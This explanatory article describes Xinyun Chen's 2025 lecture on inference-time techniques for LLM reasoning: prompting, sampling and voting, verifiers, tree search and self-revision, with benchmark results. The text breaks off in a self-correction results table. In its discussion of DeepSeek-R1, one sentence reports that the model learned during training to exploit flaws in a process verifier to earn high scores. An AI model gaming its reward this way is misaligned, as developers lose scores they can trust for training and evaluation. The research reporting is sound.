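# Xinyun Chen's 2025 lecture on inference-time techniques for LLM reasoning

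## The lecture and its first technique: prompting for longer reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. It therefore does far more computation on a math problem if it writes a page of working before the answer than if it writes only a single number. Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained model does while answering, with its weights unchanged. Researchers usually control it with a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may generate for one problem.

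On January 27, 2025, Xinyun Chen, then at Google DeepMind, gave a lecture on how to use that budget. It was the first of twelve lectures in a course on advanced language model agents. Berkeley RDI, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, also offered the course free online. Chen was a co-instructor of the course, had a doctorate from Berkeley, and had co-written several of the papers the lecture drew on. Two sets of published notes cover the lecture, *Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning* and the shorter *Inference Time Techniques*.

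The timing explains much of the lecture's emphasis. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had introduced o1, a model taught through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy kept rising as it spent longer thinking. In December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize thought o3 might still score below 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the lecture, describes another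 model trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning unprompted when they get a reasoning task, according to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* by Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026).

According to *Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning*, the new models all used some technique to produce a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning steps, before the final answer. Chen sorted the techniques for using more tokens into three routes. A model can write one longer solution, write many solutions from which some rule picks one (width), or revise a solution repeatedly (depth).

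Real systems combine long reasoning chains with multiple samples. The cheaper o3 run used 6 samples per task and the more expensive one used 1,024. Dividing the token totals by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample for both runs, so the extra 12 points came from taking more samples of chains that were already very long.

### Showing the model worked reasoning

The first approach is to change the prompt. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. In the standard version, each example is a question and its answer. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) uses a well-known example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. The standard version gives only the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought example puts the working before the answer: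 Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 plus 6 is 11.

A standard example shows the model what an answer looks like but not how to get one. When the example includes reasoning steps, a model that continues the pattern writes down its intermediate results, which become part of the text it uses to compute later tokens. It can also write more steps for a harder problem, and so use more computation on it.

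For this to work, the reasoning has to come before the answer. Pushkin and colleagues show the difference with an example they selected. Someone spills 1 liter from 10 liters of orange drink that is two-thirds water, then adds the rest to 15 liters of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water is in the mixture? Mathstral-7B, a small model tuned for math, worked through the steps and got the correct answer, 15 liters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of similar size, began with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through its explanation, but continued and ended with 16.

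*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM set a record on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems with 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. It beat a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that used a verifier, a second model trained to score answers. Both sets of lecture notes report that the gain appeared only above a certain model size. That size keeps shrinking as developers fine-tune models for chain of thought, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

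### "Let's think step by step"

Worked examples require someone to write out the reasoning for every new kind of task. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that one sentence, "Let's think step by step", often triggers a chain of thought without examples, a technique called zero-shot chain of thought.

How much the sentence helps depends heavily on the model, as two papers Chen co-wrote show. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K at 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with the sentence. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.8%. The gains probably differed because PaLM 2-L was a plain pretrained model in that test, while GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model, already wrote out its steps without being asked.

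### Having the model recall its own examples

The sentence is generic, and in experiments by Yasunaga and colleagues it did a little worse than hand-written examples. Their method, analogical prompting, is meant to provide examples without the labor of writing them by hand. A single prompt contains the problem and instructions to recall three relevant and distinct problems, explain their solutions, and then solve the original. Given a question about the chance that both pilots on a plane get fish for dinner, GPT-3.5-turbo first wrote and solved three problems about drawing colored balls from a bag. It then multiplied probabilities in the same way for the pilots and got the correct answer, 1/5.

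The paper compares four prompts on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark of high-school math competition problems. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Prompt | GSM8K, GPT-3.5-turbo | GSM8K, PaLM 2 | MATH, GPT-3.5-turbo | MATH, PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem only | 75.0 | 60.8 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| "Think step by step" | 75.8 | 78.2 | 33.9 | 29.8 |
| Five hand-written examples | 76.7 | 80.7 | 34.9 | 34.3 |
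| Examples the model writes itself | 77.8 | 81.7 | 37.3 | 34.8 |

The method beats hand-written examples in every column, a result *Inference Time Techniques* marks with two exclamation marks, but the margins are only 0.5 to 2.4 points. One point on GSM8K is 13 problems, not much more than the noise expected from a test of that size. The stronger argument for the method is that it does at least as well as hand-written examples without anyone having to write them.

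On recent problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, the researchers had the model write a short tutorial on the relevant algorithms before writing its own examples. GPT-4 then solved 19% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 17% when given three hand-written examples. When it had ten attempts at each problem, it solved 37%, compared with 31%. The tutorial has to come before the examples. On a problem about splitting a sequence so that both halves have the same product, GPT-3.5-turbo without a tutorial tended to recall problems about palindromes, which look similar but need a different method.

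None of these comparisons holds the token budget fixed. Writing three to five extra problems and solutions takes many more output tokens than responding to a "think step by step" prompt, and Yasunaga and colleagues list the added computation as a limitation. The paper does not show whether using the same number of tokens for several independent attempts would have worked better.

Weaker models gained less or nothing from generating their own examples, because a model that cannot solve the problems it recalls produces bad examples. The researchers ran GSM8K on four older OpenAI models of increasing strength. The weakest, text-curie-001, scored 2% or 3% with every prompt. The next, text-davinci-001, scored 9% with its own examples, 10% with fixed hand-written ones and 11% with the most similar solved problems from the training set. The strongest, text-davinci-003, did best with its own examples,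 scoring 61%, compared with 54% with fixed ones and 57% with retrieved ones.

It is less clear that good examples make the difference. Yasunaga and colleagues read 50 problems the method got right and 50 it got wrong. The model's self-written examples were relevant and correct in 35 of the successes, but also in 28 of the failures. In the other 15 successes, the model reached the right answer despite irrelevant or wrong examples.

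### Breaking the problem up

A chain of thought lets the model choose its own strategy, but a prompt can also prescribe one. Least-to-most prompting has the model split a problem into easier subproblems, then solve them in order with the earlier answers in its context. In the fruit drink problem, the model would work out how much orange drink remains, how much water is in it, and how much water is in the pineapple drink, then find the total amount of water. Chen had worked with Andrew Drozdov and others on a dynamic version, which selects examples to suit each subproblem.

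Different tasks need to be divided in different ways, so someone still has to decide how. Self-Discover, a 2024 paper that Chen also co-wrote, has the model make that decision. The prompt lists strategies such as decomposition and self-checking, and the model assembles a plan from them.

### Searching for a better prompt

If one sentence can double a model's accuracy, another sentence might do better still. Yang and colleagues automated the search for it with a method they named OPRO, for Optimization by PROmpting. It uses an optimizer model, which proposes instructions, and a scorer model, which tries them out. One round on GSM8K goes like this:

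1. The optimizer model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, lowest first, along with three sample problems.
2. It writes eight new instructions that should score higher.
3. The scorer model answers a fixed 3.5% of the training problems with each new instruction, and the share it gets right becomes the score.
4. The new instructions and scores join the list, and the next round begins.

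The process runs for 200 rounds by default. It tests up to 1,600 instructions on about 260 problems each, which takes about 400,000 model answers before it can be used on real questions. This computation happens once per task, unlike everything else in the lecture's first part, which happens once per problem.

The history of scores helps the loop find better instructions. When the researchers asked for 50 instructions at once, with no history, none beat the starting point, "Let's solve the problem". With the loop, "Let's do the math!" appeared within six rounds and raised training accuracy from 60.5% to 78.2%. The best instruction eventually found for PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

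*Inference Time Techniques* puts the gain over "Let's think step by step" at 8% on GSM8K. The paper reports a similar gain for PaLM 2-L, from 71.8% to 80.2%, which matches the model's accuracy with hand-written worked examples. With text-bison, another Google model, as the scorer, the best instruction reached 68.5%, which is 4.1 points above "Let's think step by step" and 2.9 above the best human-written instruction in the comparison. When GPT-4 wrote the instructions for text-bison, the best scored 62.7%, below both of those baselines. The paper also selects the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. The 8% in the notes is therefore the top of a range that they don't report.

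The gain also looks smaller given how much PaLM 2-L's accuracy varied with wording. The model scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which merges the two. These differences suggest that the search mostly finds phrases that happen to suit one model, rather than better advice about reasoning. The winning phrase did beat "Let's think step by step" by about 9 points on each of two other math benchmarks, but those tests used the same scorer model.

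Weaker optimizers do poorly here too. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 2 models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about 5 points higher than it did with two worked examples. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 27.98%, down from 48.67% with the worked examples, because the search had settled on the instruction "The correlation is present".

### Whether the prompts still help

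According to *Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning*, the best way to interact with a model changes over time and should fit what the model can do. Later evidence strongly supports this claim but goes against some of the lecture's specific techniques.

Worked examples have lost the most value as models have improved. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, always with an instruction to reason step by step. For stronger recent models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, adding eight worked examples left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" mostly made little difference, so these models were apparently not using the examples. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, still clearly benefited from them.

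Cheng and colleagues also found a flaw in common scoring scripts for GSM8K. The scripts took the last number in the output as the answer, but models prompted without examples often put the answer in a box and then kept writing, so the scripts could miss a correct answer. The examples mostly taught the model where to put the number, which made them seem to improve reasoning. This may also explain some of the advantage that older studies credited to worked examples.

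Pushkin and colleagues put numbers on the change for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, again on GSM8K:

- Mathstral, the math model, scored 83.8% with the bare problem, 86.1% with "Let's think step by step", and at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset.
- Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.6% with the bare problem, 90.9% with the sentence, and at most 87.6% with examples.
- Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special training for reasoning, scored 67.3%, 81.4% and at most 80.3%.

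So the sentence still added 14 points for the model that did not reason unprompted, and about 2 for the others. The researchers also tested a method related to analogical prompting, using examples that each model had written earlier and that the researchers had checked for correct answers. Compared with the sentence alone, the best of these prompts added 3 points for Llama and under 1 for Qwen, and lowered Mathstral's score by about half a point.

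All of these models predate the lecture, and none of them learned long reasoning the way o1 did. There is less evidence about models that did. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises against few-shot prompts for R1 because they degrade its performance on complex tasks. This fits the trend, but it is second-hand evidence.

Longer reasoning also doesn't help with every kind of task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chain of thought produced large gains in math and logic but much smaller ones elsewhere. Most of the lecture's prompting results come from GSM8K and MATH, which are math benchmarks and therefore favor chain of thought. OpenAI had also written in September 2024, before the lecture, that these benchmarks no longer separated the best models.

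Prompting for longer reasoning can badly hurt performance when the answer has to fit a strict format. In the spatial reasoning tests of *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), such a prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At another level, which required output in JSON, 11 of 13 models produced far less valid JSON with the prompt. Mistral-7B's output fell from 70.4% valid to 7.3%. The paper attributes this to the reasoning and the answer having to share a limited number of tokens.

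## Sampling many answers and choosing among them

A single chain of thought can go wrong at any step, and the later steps then build on the mistake. The second part of Chen's lecture covers methods that use the token budget to generate many answers to the same problem instead of a single chain. Choosing among the answers is the hard part, because outside of experiments the correct answer isn't known.

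### Voting on the final answer

The simplest rule is a vote, known as self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt and sample many responses (40 in the main experiments). Sampling means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, where greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the likeliest tokens. The researchers set it to 0.5 or 0.7, which gave varied reasoning.
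2. Extract the final answer from each response, such as the number after "The answer is", and ignore the reasoning.
3. Return the most common answer.

In one GSM8K problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. PaLM's greedy response subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled response computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gave 25. The method relies on different correct solutions reaching the same answer while mistakes lead to a variety of answers.

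Voting raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM and from 60.1% to 78.0% for code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. UL2, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gives most of the gain.

Choosing the response to which the model assigns the highest probability can miss the model's most probable answer. A response's probability covers only one exact wording of one line of reasoning, while an answer's probability is the sum over all the responses that end in it. A vote estimates that sum. Suppose the most probable response has a probability of 2% and ends in 40, while fifty others have 1% each and end in 25. Keeping the most probable response gives 40, but the model is far more likely to answer 25.

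In the experiments, keeping the most probable of the sampled responses improved accuracy much less than a vote over the same number of samples. Weighting each vote by the response's probability, adjusted for length, didn't improve on a plain vote. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with weighted votes and 74.4% with a plain vote. It gave nearly the same adjusted probability to all of its responses, so the weights barely changed the count.

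### When a wrong answer is in the lead

A vote over many samples selects the model's most common answer, so it is usually right only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.4, and the rest is spread thinly over many others. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, and more samples push that toward zero. Eight samples still contain at least one right answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). If the errors were instead spread evenly over seven wrong answers with a probability of 0.1 each, a single sample would still be right 30% of the time, but a vote over 100 samples would be right almost every time.

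On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on the 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question 64 times or slightly more. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger on average than the losses.

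It would help to know in advance which questions to vote on. Wang and colleagues had found on GSM8K that answers with more votes were more often right, so a split vote could serve as a warning that the answer might be wrong. On GPQA Diamond, agreement was not a reliable sign of a right answer. On the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's top answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, little better than guessing among four options.

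### Grouping programs by what they do

Counting votes requires answers that can match exactly, and two correct programs rarely have the same text. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, therefore compares what programs do when they run. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. The model writes up to a million programs for one problem.
2. The system runs them on the example tests in the problem statement and discards the roughly 99% that fail.
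3. A second model generates new test inputs. Nobody knows the correct outputs for these, but the method doesn't need them.
4. The system runs the remaining programs on the new inputs and groups those that produce the same outputs.
5. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of 10 submissions.

Because AlphaCode can submit ten programs per problem, a correct program can succeed even if its group isn't the largest. With 100,000 samples per problem, grouping raised the share of test problems solved by the largest model from 27.7% to 29.6%. Filtering and grouping together were essential, since extra samples barely helped when the system picked its submissions at random. The filter also uses the tests that came with the problem, which a plain vote does not. A large gap to perfect selection remained, as *Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning* also notes.

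More samples kept helping, but each gain of a few percentage points took ten times as many. On a separate set of validation problems, the largest model with grouping solved 21.0% with a thousand samples, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million.

### Asking the model to find the consensus

A summary has no final number to extract or output to compare. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) have the model compare the responses itself. They number the sampled responses and put them all in one prompt with the instruction "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus." The model replies with the number of the response it selects. They reason that a model can judge whether responses agree more easily than whether they are correct.

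The main test used eight samples from an instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L. The oracle row is for a selector that picks the right answer whenever it is among the eight. Figures are accuracies in percent.

| Selection | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding, one response | 85.7 | 30.8 |
| One of the eight at random | 82.9 | 28.0 |
| Voting | 90.4 | 37.9 |
| Universal self-consistency | 90.2 | 37.4 |
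| Oracle | 96.2 | 57.2 |

Voting closes 4.7 of the 10.5 points (45%) between greedy decoding and the oracle on GSM8K, and 7.1 of the 26.4 points (27%) on MATH. So on about 19% of the MATH problems, the model had produced a right answer but voting resulted in a wrong one. Universal self-consistency closes nearly as much of the gap, 43% on GSM8K and 25% on MATH.

It is more useful where counting matching answers doesn't work. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of open-ended questions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7%, as judged by a fine-tuned GPT-3. On two programming benchmarks, it scored within 0.2 points of a vote based on program outputs, without running any code.

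Chen and colleagues also list several limits of universal self-consistency. All the responses have to fit in the model's context, the text it can take in at once. On GSM8K, accuracy fell when they went from 8 responses to 16, perhaps because the model handles long prompts less well and counts imperfectly. The method doesn't yet provide a measure of confidence, while a vote count gives a rough one. The most consistent response is not always the best. For summaries of government reports, asking the model to choose the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with an expert's summary, from 40.2 to 42.4.

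### Training a model to judge solutions

Improving on consensus requires some information about correctness, so Chen next discussed using a trained verifier. In this procedure, called best-of-N, the system samples N solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares two types of verifier.

An outcome verifier is trained on complete solutions, each labeled by whether its final answer is right. These labels are easy to produce when a program can check the answer, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still labeled correct. A process verifier is trained on labels for single steps. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces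 the score to 0.06.

Labeling steps takes a lot of human work. For "Let's Verify Step by Step", people labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. When a process verifier trained on these labels chose among samples from a model based on GPT-4, the system solved 78.2% of 500 MATH test problems. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than voting, and the process verifier's lead grew with the number of samples. This comparison is unfair because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions, but process labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where the solutions were identical.

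*Inference Time Techniques* records the lecture's caution that the gain depends on the verifier, which might not generalize to other tasks. Lightman and colleagues tested this on recent exams that could not have been in the model's training data. Each method chose among 100 samples per problem, and the figures are again accuracies in percent.

| Exam | Problems | Voting | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
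| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (math contests) | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |

The outcome verifier beat voting only on the math contests, which are similar to its training data, and did worse than voting on the three AP exams. The process verifier did best on every test, including chemistry and physics. The AP exams are short, though, so the outcome verifier's 11-point loss to voting in calculus amounts to five problems.

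A later test also supports the caution. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the process verifier its developers had built for it. The verifier's scores tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of its training problems, than on other benchmarks. Averaged over 23 sets of math problems, with eight samples per problem, voting scored 71.4%, the verifier 72.7% and an oracle 79.8%. The verifier therefore closed only about 15% of the gap between voting and the oracle.

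Some newer verifiers write out their reasoning before they judge an answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one with a reward that depends only on whether its verdict on the final answer was correct. Checking the steps helps the verifier reach the right verdict, so this training can also make it better at checking individual steps. That would avoid the need for step labels.

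### Searching through partial solutions

Best-of-N scores a solution only after the model has finished it. With a scorer that can judge unfinished solutions, the system can drop a bad start early and use the tokens on other attempts. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) searches this way without training a verifier, using GPT-4 both to propose steps and to rate them.

Their best-known test is the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each round of the search goes like this:

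1. GPT-4 proposes possible next equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. It rates each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" for reaching 24. The system collects three ratings for each.
3. The system keeps the five best results and starts the next round from those.

Three rounds use up the four numbers. On 100 relatively hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought, 9% with a vote over 100 chains, and 74% with tree search. About 60% of the single chains had failed after the first equation, and an ordinary chain of thought has no step that makes the model go back and try another.

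Tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per game, fewer than the 6,700 or so for 100 chains of thought, so it did not win just by using more tokens. Even an oracle choosing from those 100 chains would have solved only 49% of the games. Tree search cost more, though, at $0.74 per game against $0.47.

Tree search suits the Game of 24 unusually well, because the game takes only three short steps and a model can often quickly identify remaining numbers that can't make 24. On 100 GSM8K problems, a simple version of tree search scored 90%, compared with 86% for a chain of thought. Tree search also needs a strong model. With GPT-3.5 both proposing and rating the steps, it solved 19% of the Game of 24 problems. Using GPT-4 only for the rating raised that to 31%, while using GPT-4 only for the proposals raised it to 64%, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings here.

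Ratings mattered more in small crosswords. GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognize a correct word and rejected it. For example, it treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". The search then abandoned a branch that contained the solution.

Cinquin and colleagues found the same weakness in a trained verifier. None of their tree searches beat best-of-8, despite generating considerably more tokens. The best search scored 71.9%, compared with 72.7% for best-of-8, and one that always expanded the highest-scoring partial solution scored 46.0%. The correlation between the verifier's scores and eventual correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search, unlike best-of-N, relies on those early scores. The study covers only one verifier and one model, which doesn't produce long reasoning like o1's.

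*DeepSeek-R1* lists process verifiers and Monte Carlo tree search, the search method used in the Go program AlphaGo, among its unsuccessful attempts. During training, the model learned to exploit flaws in the verifier to get high scores. Tree search was difficult because text has vastly more possible continuations than chess, and a poor scorer misleads every step. These were mainly problems with using the methods for training. The paper suggests that tree search could still help at inference time, given a good scorer.

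### Voting with reasoning models

Voting can correct fewer errors when a model is usually right the first time. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled several responses from Gemini 2.5 models and had another model pick the most consistent one. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, to 99.6% with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. The smaller Flash-Lite improved up to about 10 samples and got slightly worse after 15. Loo concludes that sampling by default is wasteful. That seems right for easy problems, but the test provides little evidence about hard ones. Pro's 1.6-point gain amounts to eight problems at most, but it cut the model's errors by four-fifths.

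Reasoning can also make a model's wrong answers more likely to match, and matching errors are what make a vote fail. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares the same Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on and off, measuring how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the rate was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. It rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks.

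Reasoning also left far fewer problems where this could matter, cutting the share on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly canceled out. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned at length. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to responses that looked more confident, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

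On harder problems, selection increasingly fails because no sample contains the right answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest problems. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. That 9-point gap is about half of PaLM 2-L's gap on MATH with eight samples. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect verifier could not have fixed most of the errors.

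Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers per problem and replaced the voted answer when enough of them agreed on a different one. Eight more chains of thought from the same model almost never changed the result. Having the model write eight programs and running them worked better. When at least six programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Adding answers from a second, stronger model helped the weakest of the three models, but switching to the stronger model helped more. Eight votes from the stronger model alone scored higher than the same eight combined with 16 from the weaker one.

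## Having the model revise its own answer

When a model samples many answers, it writes each one from scratch, so it can't use a mistake in one to avoid the same mistake in the next. The third part of Chen's lecture covered methods that instead use the token budget to revise an answer in response to feedback, often several times. The feedback can come from the model itself or from outside it, for example from running a program the model wrote. According to *Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning*, revision helps when there is good outside feedback, but it makes reasoning worse when nothing outside the model indicates whether an answer is right.

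### The basic loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that needs only one model:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. A second prompt has it write feedback that names a specific fault and a way to fix it. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the feedback was that the loop was slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better.
3. A third prompt has it rewrite the answer, with all earlier answers and feedback in its context.
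4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to four times, unless the feedback says to stop.

Having the model revise its own answer helped most with writing. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses to its first ones 74.6% of the time. On math problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's didn't improve. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the math answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains rose to 5 points or more.

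At least one of the writing gains came from a weak first prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44% to 67%. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the first prompt did not clearly require all of the concepts. When they added that requirement, a single response covered 81.8%, and revising it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

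*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds an evaluator and a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and it starts the next attempt with up to three of these notes in its context. In one text-based household game, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first and then failed to find the lamp. The model wrote in its note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded.

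The evaluator was different for each kind of task:

- **Household tasks (ALFWorld).** The game reports when a task is complete. A simple rule ends an attempt that takes more than 30 actions or keeps repeating one without effect. The model completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts.
- **Questions about Wikipedia articles (HotPotQA).** The evaluator compares each answer with the correct one. GPT-4, which could search Wikipedia, went from 39% to 51% on 100 questions.
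- **Programming.** The model writes up to six tests of its own and runs its program on them. GPT-4 went from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, another set.

The HotPotQA result relies on an oracle, so it doesn't show how well the method works when nobody knows the answer. The programming results depend on how good the model's tests are. The loop stops as soon as a program passes them, but programs that passed were still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% without the loop and 68% with it. When the researchers removed the tests and kept the written reflections, the score fell to 52%, because the model kept editing programs that were already correct.

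### Debugging with test results

Programming suits revision because running a program gives information that the model doesn't have. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares four kinds of feedback:

- **Simple:** one sentence says whether the program is right or wrong.
- **Unit test:** the feedback includes the results of running the program on test cases.
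- **Code explanation:** the model explains its program line by line and compares the explanation with the task.
- **Trace:** the model works through what the program would do at each step for a sample input. It does this in its own text, without running anything.

In the paper's main example, the model has to write a query in the database language SQL that finds customers with both an "On Road" and a "Shipped" order. Its first query joins the two conditions with OR. While explaining this query, the model notes that it returns customers with either status instead of both, so it changes OR to AND. The new query returns nothing because it looks for a single order with both statuses. The third version, which is correct, searches for each status separately and uses INTERSECT to keep the customers who appear in both lists.

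The main results for programs with tests are below, in percent. In TransCoder, the model translates C++ to Python. Codex is another name for code-davinci-002.

| Feedback | TransCoder, Codex | TransCoder, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No revision | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Simple | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Unit test | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Unit test and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
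| Unit test and trace | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |
| Best result without running tests | 83.9 | 78.4 | 66.2 | 76.4 |

The largest gains were 12 to 13 points on TransCoder and 9 on MBPP. Without running the tests, GPT-4 gained only 1 point on TransCoder and about 4 on MBPP. TransCoder is an unusually favorable case because the model sees all ten tests for each problem and revises only programs that fail one, so it can't break a program that already passes. On MBPP it sees one of the three tests, and the other two stay hidden until the final scoring.

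Spider, a set of database questions, has no tests. Simple feedback did not improve Codex's accuracy on Spider, while explanations raised it from 81.3% to 84.1%, and by 9 points on the hardest questions. The paper's summary reports a consistent gain of 2 to 3% on Spider, but that applies to Codex, while GPT-4 gained 0.4 points.

Debugging can also replace some sampling. On Spider, Codex did as well by debugging one program as by writing 16 and choosing the most common result. Starting with 8 programs and debugging beat choosing from 32. These counts exclude the explanations and revisions the model writes while debugging, so the reduction in tokens is smaller.

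### Revising without outside information

Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model judges its own reasoning. Chen was one of the two lead authors. The model answers, reviews its answer, then uses the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. In a separate oracle condition, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. The GSM8K results are in percent. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on the full test set and the other models on 200 questions each.

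| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With an oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
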